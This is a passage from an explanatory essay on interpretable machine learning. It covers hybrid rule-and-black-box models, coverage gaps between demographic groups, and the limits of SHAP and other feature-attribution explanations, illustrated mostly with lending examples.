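Rudin's view is plausible because a dataset rarely has a single best model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the "Rashomon effect", in which many models predict almost equally well but use different features or structures. A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the set contains a simple model, a lender can use it and lose almost no accuracy. However, even a large set may not contain one, so the lender has to check.

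Wang and Lin's *Hybrid Predictive Models* (2021), the published version of their preprint, compares three black boxes with eight interpretable models on four datasets. The table gives the best test accuracy for each type of model. An additive model sums one curve per feature.

| Prediction | Black box | Tree or rules (under 30 leaves or rules) | Linear or additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (census) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
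| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Acceptance of a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | 66.5% |
| Frisking after a police stop | 70.2% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

A small tree loses little more than one point of accuracy on the census data. On the juvenile data, the most accurate model is the 303-weight Lasso model discussed earlier, which is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

The coupon data are the best evidence here against calling the trade-off a myth. The gap is almost ten points, although the test set had only about 400 customers. The black boxes ranged from 70.3% to 77.4%, so a company that picked the worst one could lose seven points without gaining any transparency. Better trees might narrow the gap, because the programs that fitted these trees added splits one at a time, like the older algorithm in Rudin and colleagues' comparison of two trees.

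The accuracy lost by making a model interpretable therefore depends on the data, and a modeller can measure it only by fitting both kinds of model.

### Rules for some cases, a black box for the rest

In their preprint, Wang and Lin hypothesised that even when a black box is more accurate overall, some cases could be easy enough for a simple model to predict as well, or almost as well. Their gated hybrid uses a set of positive rules and a set of negative rules. If a case meets any positive rule, the hybrid predicts yes. Otherwise, if it meets any negative rule, the hybrid predicts no. If no rule applies, the black box makes the prediction.

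The hybrid's interpretable coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide. It is 0 for a pure black box and 1 for a pure rule model. To choose a rule set R, Wang and Lin minimise

Λ(R) = ℓ(R) + α₁ × Ω(R) − α₂ × E(R),

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the whole hybrid gets wrong, Ω is the number of conditions in the rules and E is the coverage. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how many errors the modeller will accept for simpler rules and for more coverage.

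Suppose α₁ is 0.001 and α₂ is 0.05, and the modeller considers a new rule with two conditions that would cover another 10% of cases. The conditions add 0.002 to Λ and the coverage subtracts 0.005, so the rule is worth adding if it raises the error by less than 0.003. Among 10,000 applicants, the rule would decide 1,000 cases and could make up to 29 more mistakes on them than the black box would and still be worth adding.

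There are too many possible rule sets to try them all, so Wang and Lin use a random search. It starts with no rules, then repeatedly adds or removes one. It sometimes accepts a change that makes Λ worse, to avoid getting stuck, but less often as it goes on.

The search needs only the black box's predictions for the training cases and the true outcomes. A bank could therefore build rules around another company's score without seeing how that company computes it.

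Wang and Lin also built a version with a linear model in place of the rules. It computes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with two thresholds. A sum at or above the higher threshold gives a yes, a sum at or below the lower one gives a no, and the black box decides the cases in between.

### What the hybrids achieved

One of the census hybrids has two rules, both of which predict an income below $50,000. One covers people with no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree and a job outside technical support. The other covers people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains, work fewer than 40 hours a week and are not married to a civilian. (The caption in the published article says that these rules predict juvenile delinquency, but they clearly concern income.)

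The two rules cover 71.6% of cases, and the black box decides the rest. The black box is AdaBoost, a boosting method that gives more weight to cases earlier trees got wrong. The hybrid's accuracy is 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. Because AdaBoost decides the remaining cases exactly as before, all the extra errors are among the people the rules cover. There are about 60 more errors among these roughly 7,000 people in the test set, but their predictions come with a complete explanation.

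The small tree in the table above has the same 85.0% accuracy as the hybrid and covers everyone. The hybrid's only advantage is that its readable part is shorter, with nine conditions.

A hybrid is easier to justify on the juvenile data, where two rules cover 80.0% of the children. The hybrid's accuracy is 90.6%, against 90.4% for its black box alone, a difference of about two children in the test set. The positive rule predicts delinquency for children who report that someone has attacked them with a weapon, that someone has threatened them with one, and that their friends have deliberately damaged property. No tree or rule model with fewer than 30 leaves or rules was more than 88.6% accurate. On these data, the hybrid therefore provided short explanations for most of its predictions with no measurable loss of accuracy.

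On the coupon data, accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose. Wang and Lin show this loss only as a curve, but the ten-point gap between AdaBoost and the best interpretable model indicates how much accuracy could be lost. Accuracy also fell steadily on the police-stop data.

Another test of hybrids used data on 12,907 patients, 8.5% of whom developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. One hybrid has five rules with 19 conditions in total, covers 51% of patients and attaches a probability to each rule. One rule assigns a 29% risk to diabetic patients who take blood-pressure medication, have a high level of a clotting protein and don't have peripheral artery disease. Another assigns a 13% risk to patients with clear neck arteries and certain levels of lung capacity, blood pressure and waist measurement.

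When a patient meets both descriptions, the hybrid uses the rule that covers more people, which here is the 13% rule. A large waist and raised blood pressure can therefore lower a diabetic patient's predicted risk by more than half. This is a good example of a remark by Rudin and colleagues, quoted by Vidal and Ferry, that "understandable models have understandable flaws". A cardiologist could find the flaw by reading the rules, and a programmer could fix it by giving priority to the rule with the higher risk.

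A fully interpretable Lasso model with 19 non-zero weights, which covers every patient, had a higher AUC than several hybrid rule sets of about the same size. Wang and Lin suggest that a hybrid may still suit people who find weighted sums too complicated and prefer rules they can check at a glance. For people who can read a short scorecard, the hybrids it outperformed have no advantage over the Lasso model.

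### Setting the coverage in advance

A bank may want to promise that at least 70% of its decisions will have a complete explanation. Wang and Lin's method makes that difficult because the modeller can't set coverage directly, only α₂, and the search is random. Ferry and colleagues ran the method repeatedly on the census data. Coverage jumped from 0 to about 50% at one setting, and runs with identical settings could give different coverage.

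They found a similar problem with the Companion Rule List, a method that produces several hybrids from one list of rules, each switching to the black box after a different rule. They tried it on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida that is used to predict reoffending. In half of the runs, a user who wanted coverage of at least 50% would have had to accept about 75%.

Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum coverage and rejects any list of rules that decides a smaller share of the training cases. In their tests, coverage of new cases was very close to coverage of the training cases.

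HybridCORELS also replaces the random search with branch and bound, which finds the best solution without examining every candidate. It builds lists one rule at a time and scores each list by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest score that any continuation could reach. That minimum includes the errors the list has already made and some errors on cases with identical features but different outcomes, because no model can get all of those right.

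For example, suppose the first rule makes 60 errors on 1,000 training cases, another 10 errors are unavoidable, and λ is 0.01. Any continuation has at least two rules, so its score is at least 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. If the algorithm has already found a list with a score of 0.085, it can discard every continuation of that first rule. When it has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal.

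### Training the rules before or after the black box

Developers can fit the black box first and then choose the rules, as Wang and Lin do. Every mistake the black box makes on the training cases is then known, so the algorithm can pick rules that correct some of them. It minimises a score that includes the hybrid's actual training error.

HybridCORELS can also fit the rules first. The black box hasn't been trained yet, so HybridCORELS fits the rules as if the black box will make only the unavoidable errors on the remaining cases. The developer then trains the black box on all the cases, but gives more weight to those the rules don't cover. With a moderate setting, each of those cases counts about 2.7 times as much as a covered case.

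This specialisation usually helped. With AdaBoost and a weight of about 7.4, it improved the black box's test accuracy in 93% of experiments, and the largest gain at any weight was 2.27 points. When the rules covered nearly everything, too much weight could make the black box overfit the few remaining cases.

If the black box is trained first, the proof of optimality shows that, for that black box and minimum coverage, no other list built from a fixed set of at most 300 candidate rules has a better combination of training error and length. If the rules are learned first, the hybrid as a whole is provably optimal only if the black box later makes no avoidable errors. Neither proof extends to new cases, and a search that reaches its time limit, one hour in these experiments, does not prove optimality.

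On new cases, HybridCORELS was usually at least as accurate as the random methods. But on one split of American employment data, the version that fits the black box first reached 73.7% accuracy with 73.0% coverage. A Companion Rule List, which comes with no proof, matched that accuracy with 75.8% coverage. The dependable control over coverage is probably more useful to a bank than the proof.

HybridCORELS could cover about 70% of cases in the employment and census data without losing accuracy compared with the black box alone. This result is more trustworthy than Wang and Lin's curves because Ferry and colleagues selected their hybrids on one set of held-back cases and measured accuracy on another.

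### The claimed best level of coverage

Ferry and colleagues also argue that there is a "sweet spot", a level of coverage at which a hybrid generalises best and may even be more accurate than the black box alone. Their argument uses an upper bound on the probability that a hybrid with no training errors will have a true error rate above t. If the region that the rules cover is known in advance, and two small terms are left out, the bound is

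B(t) ≈ K × (c + (1 − c)e⁻ᵗ)ᴹ + S × ((1 − c) + c × e⁻ᵗ)ᴹ,

where c is the coverage, M is the number of training cases, K is the number of possible black-box models and S is the number of possible simple ones. The K term grows when coverage is high, because few cases remain to train the black box. The S term grows when coverage is low, because few cases remain to fit the rules. Somewhere in between, the sum is lowest.

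The bound is too loose to locate that point in practice. In Ferry and colleagues' example, the simple models are the roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ decision trees three levels deep that can be built from 200 yes-or-no features. With 1,000 training cases and 50% coverage, the bound is above 1 for every error rate below about 9%, even if the black-box family is no larger. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information there. Yet Ferry and colleagues compare levels of coverage by the area under the bound across all error rates, and most of that area comes from that range. The argument also assumes that some hybrid makes no errors.

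They warn readers not to rely too heavily on the exact values and to look for the best coverage by experiment. Their experiments give the idea some support. On the COMPAS data, hybrids whose rules came first were consistently more accurate than the black box alone at some levels of coverage. One of them uses three rules about age and prior crimes to decide 42.7% of cases and has a test accuracy of 68.1%. The improvement appeared mainly on this dataset and with this method, so a developer should not count on it.

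### Decision trees that can defer

Many organisations already use decision trees. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, let some leaves of a tree pass their cases to a black box instead of making a prediction. They compare three algorithms:

- PI-Branches searches for the best tree with deferring leaves, in the same spirit as HybridCORELS.
- CART-and-convert grows an ordinary tree with CART, a standard program, and afterwards decides which leaves should defer.
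- PI-CART grows the tree one split at a time, as CART does, but takes the option to defer into account at each split.

At each leaf, CART-and-convert compares the number of errors from predicting the majority outcome with the black box's errors plus a penalty for each case deferred to it. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf and 30 of them do not have the majority outcome, so predicting that outcome makes 30 errors. The black box makes 18 errors on the same cases. If the modeller sets the penalty at 0.1 of an error per case, the total for deferring is 18 + 10 = 28, and the cases go to the black box. If the penalty is 0.15, the total is 33, and the leaf predicts the majority outcome.

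Schwartz and colleagues tested the algorithms on 20 datasets and averaged the results over 15 of them. They left out two datasets on which PI-Branches ran out of memory and three artificial problems on which growing a tree one split at a time is known to fail. PI-Branches did much better on those three.

On the other 15 datasets, average accuracy across all levels of coverage was between 84.8% and 85.4% for every algorithm. The differences reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no algorithm was consistently better. Requiring more coverage lowered accuracy slightly. For PI-Branches, it fell from 86.1% with a minimum coverage of 25% to 84.1% with a minimum of 75%.

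They had expected CART-and-convert to be only a baseline, and they offer a mathematical explanation for its success. If the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, it doesn't matter much which region the tree leaves to it. If CART also finds nearly the best ordinary tree and the conversion is nearly optimal, the converted tree's error rate is at most 12.5 percentage points above the lowest possible for the same coverage. That margin is wide, but it shrinks when the ordinary tree is accurate, to 4.5 points for a tree with a 5% error rate.

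On a dataset constructed so that the black box was much better in some regions than in others, the two algorithms that plan for deferral did outperform CART-and-convert. A lender whose black box works much worse for, say, self-employed applicants than for others would have a reason to use one of those two algorithms.

### Concepts as inputs to the tree

Developers can use a readable tree on photographs only after a first stage turns the pixels into features people understand, as in Greybox XAI. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network detects concepts such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second model makes the prediction from those concepts alone. A user can correct a wrongly detected concept and see how the prediction changes. The second model is supposed to be interpretable, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that developers often use another neural network for it.

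They replaced that network, which had about 60,000 adjustable numbers, with a deferring tree and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 concepts. The tree was eight levels deep, which allows 256 leaves, enough for one per species. When it deferred, a large image-recognition network predicted the species directly from the pixels. The hybrid matched the accuracy of the original concept bottleneck model, with the tree classifying 57% of the photographs.

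Two photographs that follow the same path through the tree always get the same prediction, so the path fully explains the second stage. As with Greybox XAI, the path doesn't explain why the network detected a concept. The 57% is therefore the share of predictions that have an explanation starting from the concepts, and a user has to check the concepts against the photograph.

### Which cases go to the black box

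Coverage measures how many predictions come with a complete explanation, but not whether those are the predictions that need one. These hybrids tend to handle easy cases with the readable model and send hard ones to the black box. Wang and Lin's linear hybrid does this by design, because it defers exactly those cases whose weighted sum lies between its thresholds. If it were used for lending, applicants with very good or very bad records would get an explanation, but borderline applicants would not. Borderline applicants often have the most to gain from knowing what affected the decision, because a single clerical error could change it.

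Coverage can also differ between favourable and unfavourable decisions. Both rules in the census hybrid predict a low income, so AdaBoost makes every high-income prediction. If a lender approved only people with a predicted income above $50,000, the rules would explain most of its refusals and none of its approvals. That would suit applicants fairly well, since few people contest an approval. But if the rules identified only safe borrowers, the black box would make every refusal, and coverage could still be 71.6%. A lender should therefore report coverage separately for approvals and refusals.

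Coverage also counts every rule as an explanation, even if the rule makes little sense. Wang and Lin built a hybrid to predict whether Yelp users had marked reviews of doctors as useful. One of its rules predicts yes if a review contains "age" and doesn't contain "worth". A reader can follow that rule without knowing why it should work. The hybrid covered 64.9% of reviews with an accuracy of 60.5%, on data in which half of the reviews had been marked useful.

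Explaining easy cases is still worthwhile. The pneumonia model's low risk predictions for asthma patients were confident and wrong, and any doctor who read a list of rules would have seen a rule that made them. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could certify the rules once and then regularly check only the deferred decisions. If the rules covered 70% of cases, a bank with 10,000 applications would have 3,000 left to check. Its staff would have to judge those applications on their own or use a post hoc explanation, which Wang and Lin suggest for the cases their rules don't cover.

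### Unequal coverage between groups

If the rules mostly cover one group of people, members of other groups will get fewer explanations. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the difference in coverage between the most and least covered groups. If the rules decide 80% of men's cases and 50% of women's, the difference is 0.30. The measure does not depend on the hybrid's predictions.

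The study tested Wang and Lin's rule sets, the Companion Rule List and both versions of HybridCORELS on the COMPAS, census and employment data, and measured gaps by age, gender and race. For each method, it used ten settings that produce different levels of coverage, and with each setting it trained one hybrid on the original data and 1,000 more on random resamples. It sorted the hybrids into four ranges of coverage and kept those that were nearly as accurate as a reference model in the same range. For example, if the reference model had a 20% error rate, a hybrid's error rate could be at most 20.2%. The hybrids that were kept approximate each method's Rashomon set, which is too large to list in full.

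Gaps appeared in nearly every test, and several were close to 1.0, which means that the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. One of the hybrids that Ferry and colleagues published for the employment data shows how easily this can happen. It has two rules:

1. If a person is in the middle age band and has no cognitive difficulty, predict that they are employed.
2. Otherwise, if they are in the highest age band, predict that they are not employed.

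The rules cover everyone in the highest age band and nobody in the lowest, so the gap in coverage by age is 1.0. This can happen without anyone intending it, because age predicts employment well and a short rule that uses it covers many people at once.

Readable rules can cover some racial groups less often than others even if no rule mentions race. On the COMPAS data, the rules in Wang and Lin's method generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of the other groups. Rules such as "no prior crimes and aged 30 or over" can have this effect if the groups differ in age or in recorded prior crimes.

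The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. Jabbar Zare and colleagues see this as a sign that combining two models amplifies the disparity, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. With two groups of equal size and 90% coverage overall, the gap can't exceed 0.20, because the most uneven split is 100% coverage in one group and 80% in the other. With 50% coverage overall, the gap can reach 1.0.

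A group with low coverage isn't necessarily worse off in every way. In the employment example, all the older people get an explanation, but the explanation is their age, and the rule will be wrong about every one of them who has a job. When developers fit the rules after the black box, any loss of accuracy also falls on the people the rules cover. A coverage gap shows that two groups get different treatment, but an auditor also has to compare their error rates to find out which group is better off.

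### Arbitrary routing, and what a constraint can fix

The same experiments show that two hybrids with almost identical accuracy may differ in whether they send the same person to the rules or to the black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues take the share p of hybrids whose rules cover a person and calculate the person's arbitrariness as 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|. A person covered in 90% of the hybrids scores 0.2, and one covered in half of them scores 1. Scores were low when coverage was very low or very high, and substantially higher in between.

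An applicant with a high score gets a readable reason from one hybrid and none from another, and the bank can't use accuracy to choose between the two. The scores probably overstate how much of this difference is due to chance, because each range combines hybrids that cover different shares of applicants. If one hybrid covers 26% of applicants and another covers 49%, they must treat at least 23% of applicants differently, whatever rules they use.

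To reduce the coverage gaps between groups, the researchers added a constraint to HybridCORELS. Before accepting a list as its new best, the algorithm checks the gap on the training data and rejects the list if the gap exceeds a limit, which was 0.05 in most tests. On the COMPAS data, the constraint substantially reduced both the typical and the largest gaps among new cases. Accuracy changed little, and the lists became only slightly longer. Evidently, some of the many nearly equivalent lists covered the groups more evenly.

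The constraint often reduced differences in the predictions too, although it doesn't limit them directly. One measure was the largest difference between groups in the share of actual reoffenders whom the hybrid identified. When the researchers tightened the limit on the gender gap from 0.25 to 0.05, this difference fell from about 0.25 to about 0.18 among the hybrids with the highest coverage. The improvement was smaller or inconsistent in some other settings.

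The method works only if the lender knows which group each person in the training data belongs to. The researchers also tested age, gender and race only one at a time. Coverage can be equal between men and women and equal across races, yet still be very low for women of one race. The researchers leave such combinations to future work.

The constraint also made no clear difference to arbitrariness. It can equalise the shares of men and women who get a reason, but which individuals get one still depends on which list the bank happens to train.

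## Whether an explanation matches the model

When a bank uses only a black box, or when a hybrid's rules don't cover an applicant, the bank can offer only a post hoc explanation. A separate method produces that explanation, so it can be wrong about how the model reached its prediction even when the prediction is correct.

### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes. It is plausible if it looks right to someone who knows the subject. It is stable if it stays much the same when the analyst runs the method again or explains a nearly identical case.

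Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation matches the model. If an explanation of the pneumonia model had listed asthma as a reason for a high predicted risk, doctors would have found it sensible. But it would have been false, because the model treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

Stability is also an unreliable sign that an explanation matches the model. A method that named debt as the main reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable but useless. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between similar applicants because the model's prediction does. IBM's two-rule model predicts Bad for an applicant with a risk estimate of 74 and 17 satisfactory accounts, and Good for one with the same estimate and 18 accounts. But if two runs of a method explain the same prediction differently, the difference must come from the method, usually from random sampling.

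Garouani and colleagues cite a definition of fidelity under which an explanation must describe the model accurately across its entire feature space. No explanation of a single prediction could meet that standard, so it is fairer to judge a local explanation by whether it accurately describes the model for that case and similar ones. Even this is hard to check for methods like LIME because, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, users typically don't know how accurate a local approximation is or how far from the case it holds.

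### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin argued in a 2019 article that if an explanation agreed with the model on every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases.

This is true of surrogates, because a surrogate gives an output for every case. One that matches a bank's decisions for 90% of 10,000 applicants gives the wrong decision for the other 1,000, and the applicants can't tell which group they are in. But an explanation doesn't have to give an output for every case. For the applicant with high debt and a missed payment in the earlier example, the statement "without the debt, the predicted risk would be 0.30 instead of 0.60" is exactly true, even though it is much simpler than most models and leaves a lot out.

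Logicians have developed a more ambitious kind of true summary. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define a set of features as sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, a set X is sufficient for a case v if

f(x) = f(v) for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X.

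They call X an abductive explanation if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee.

In IBM's refusal of applicant 1272, the rule that applied includes both the risk estimate of 65 and the 17 accounts. But 65 is below the thresholds in both rules, so the model would predict Bad for any number of accounts, and opening an eighteenth would not help the applicant. The abductive explanation therefore contains only the risk estimate, which is sufficient for the prediction.

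For a large model, the smallest sufficient set may still contain most of the features, and it can take too long to compute. A true explanation can also mislead by omission. An officer who hears only about the debt may assume that the missed payment made no difference. Rudin's dilemma is a strong objection to surrogates, but it does not show that every short explanation is false.

Faithfulness is harder to judge for feature attributions. A Shapley value is an average of differences in the model's output, so in one sense it is faithful if the software computes it exactly. But it can mislead people who use it to infer how the model would respond to a change in an input.

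### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from debt alone. An applicant owes 10,000, and the baseline consists of two past applicants, one with no debt and one who owes 20,000. The table gives the predicted risks from two possible models.

| Debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 9,000 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 (the applicant) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
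| 11,000 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The average prediction for the baseline is 0.10 in both models, so debt gets a share of 0.20 in both. But paying off 1,000 would lower the applicant's predicted risk under model A and raise it under model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete, which is another name for Shapley's efficiency property (the shares add up), and linear. By linear they mean that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies it by the distance. The theorem needs two assumptions:

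- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Under these assumptions, any share can occur with any model behaviour near the case. This is because completeness ties the share to the model's predictions for the baseline, and in a flexible model those predictions can change without affecting its behaviour near the case.

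Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from the share alone, whether a model behaves like A or like B. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of recognising any model that behaves like A, and sensitivity its lowest chance of recognising any that behaves like B. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule does better than guessing in the worst case.

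The worst case may be rare, and the theorem does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models that lenders train. A lender could also rule out model B by requiring that predicted risk never fall as debt rises, but the lender would then know the direction of the effect without any attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study average performance, using the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the prediction at x = 1 and state that the sign of the share contradicts the model's slope there in 25% to 50% of models whenever the baseline's average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1. This holds if the baseline's average x is also zero, but not for every baseline that meets their condition. With n = 2 and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the sign is wrong for about 31% of models. With the whole baseline at 0.8, it is wrong for only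 about 2%, although the average of x² is 0.64 in both cases. The second case suggests that comparing an applicant with similar people makes the sign of a share more reliable.

### Testing the theorem on trained networks

Real training might produce better-behaved models than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained their predictions for 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They tested whether they could tell from the attribution if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

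SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the model's plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

The test of direction was stricter on SHAP than necessary, because it was based on reading a large positive share as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That inference can fail even for a linear model. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a credit score for each year of account age, the average age is 10 years and the applicant's is 4. The share is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, but an older account would still raise the score. A reader who divides −12 by the −6-year difference from the average gets the correct effect of +2 points per year.

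This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients did better in their experiments with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No applicant is below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of a feature's share matches the direction of its effect in a linear model. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the common reading of a positive share, but weaker evidence about careful readers. The theorem covers careful readers too, but only in the worst case.

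As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. To find out how the output changes if debt falls by 1,000, an analyst can lower the debt by 1,000 and run the model again. Checking a whole region of inputs takes more runs and requires a limit on how steep the model can be, since otherwise the analyst could miss a spike between the tested values. They calculate that, for ten features that may each change by 5%, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1%, without false alarms, if the slope is at most 1. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

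Another remedy is to give shares to groups of features as well as to single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can represent them. For the applicant with debt and a missed payment, a chart that gives 0.20 to the debt and 0.30 to the missed payment does not show that the two problems make each other worse. If the chart instead gives 0.10 to the debt, 0.20 to the missed payment and 0.20 to the combination, a reader can see this and could reconstruct the whole model. But the FICO data's 23 features form 253 pairs, so a complete chart of this kind would soon become as hard to follow as the model.

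### When Shapley values favour an irrelevant feature

A second criticism concerns the ranking of features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. To put its numbers in lending terms, suppose a model predicts the profit on a loan in thousands.

| | No steady job | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | −0.5 | 1.5 |
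| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has both a guarantor and a steady job, so the predicted profit is 1. The guarantor alone is enough for that prediction, so losing the job would not change it. The baseline is a population in which all four combinations of guarantor and job status are equally common, and the average prediction is 0.75.

| Order | Added by guarantor | Added by job |
|---|---|---|
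| Guarantor first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Job first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.25 |

The explanation assigns zero attribution to the feature that determines the prediction and all of it to the feature that has no effect. Because the two features are independent in this population, marginal and conditional sampling give the same result, so neither avoids the problem.

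To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, for each of the 16 possible inputs. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value (ignoring the sign) than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value.

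These percentages count a function if it fails on even one of its 16 inputs. Out of about a million combinations of function and input, the larger-value failure occurred in at most 10%, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in at most one in 630. Lenders' models are also not a random sample of all possible functions. The counts prove that the failures are not isolated oddities, but they don't indicate how often a loan officer would encounter one.

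The same group has answered other objections with further examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to features with more than two values and to models that choose among several classes. The 2026 paper includes a model whose output varies continuously with its inputs, and the relevant feature still gets a score of zero.

### What "irrelevant" means

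A defender of Shapley values can accept these calculations and deny that they refute anything. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* explains that marginal Shapley values give zero to any feature that never changes the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The steady job raises the predicted profit from −0.5 to 1.5 for applicants without a guarantor, and is irrelevant only for applicants who have one. The job matters to the Shapley value because it compares this applicant with a population in which half the people have no guarantor.

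The guarantor also gets zero because of the comparison. A guarantor raises the predicted profit for people without a steady job and lowers it for people with one, and the two effects cancel in this population. If the baseline is instead one applicant with a steady job and no guarantor, the guarantor gets −0.5 and the job gets zero, as the critics would want.

Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. The counterexamples are conclusive by that definition, but it assumes that importance means relevance to the single prediction being explained. The examples therefore prove only that two reasonable meanings of "important" can give opposite rankings.

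This defence works only if readers know what a chart measures, and even specialists get this wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting attributions, wrongly describes the marginal Shapley value as the amount the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. In the guarantor example, a loan officer who read the chart that way would conclude that the bank could release the guarantor without affecting the predicted profit, but the model predicts a change of 0.5.

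The critics keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity it divides among the features. A set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the example, the guarantor then gets 1 and the job gets 0. These "corrected" scores are always zero for irrelevant features and never zero for relevant ones. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from research on databases, responds to the doubts about SHAP by suggesting a further family of measures.

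The corrected scores don't show how large a feature's effect is or whether it raises or lowers the prediction, both of which a loan officer would want to know. Sufficiency also has to hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur, so a feature can count as relevant because of a combination that no real applicant could have.

For complex models, checking every combination takes too long, so Létoffé and colleagues check sufficiency only on a sample of cases. They allow the sample to be the training data, which can make the guarantee meaningless. If nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, fixing the income leaves only the applicant's own record. Income then counts as sufficient by itself, even if the model ignores it.

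### Checks that methods can fail

Researchers had doubts about explanation methods well before these theorems. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published a sanity check for methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the highlighted pixels before and after. An explanation of what the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Some popular methods still highlighted almost the same pixels, because they were mostly detecting edges in the image. People had found the results convincing because the edges outlined the object.

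A method can pass this check without being informative. SHAP's shares generally change when random weights change the predictions, but this follows from completeness, which also contributes to the limitation that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

Explanation methods can also contradict each other, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. They compared popular methods on the same predictions and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Data scientists told the researchers they had no principled way to resolve such conflicts and often chose the method they preferred.

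Létoffé and colleagues recently compared the feature rankings from the SHAP software with those from their corrected scores on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits, using 50 cases from each table and 20 digits. Their measure of overlap gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a table of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 on census data and zero on the digits.

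They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated. This conclusion is too strong for the smaller tables. The iris data have only four features, and with the same settings, two random rankings of four features would have an average overlap score of about 0.41, while two identical rankings would score 0.94. The methods agreed well there and poorly on data with many features.

Two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, as in the guarantor example, where SHAP credits the job and the corrected scores credit the guarantor. Averaging several methods' charts would therefore combine numbers that measure different things.

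A developer can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone could build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP gave innocent-looking explanations. They exploited the fact that both methods run the model on artificial cases that may not resemble real ones. Good behaviour on those cases proves little about decisions on real people, so a regulator should not accept a lender's attribution charts as evidence that its model is fair. Comparing the model's decisions on real applications is a more direct test.

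### Tests with a known answer

One way to settle such arguments is to test explanation methods on a model whose correct explanation is already known, but it is difficult to decide what counts as correct. Garouani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still had no standard measure of whether LIME or a close variant of it was more useful for a given purpose.

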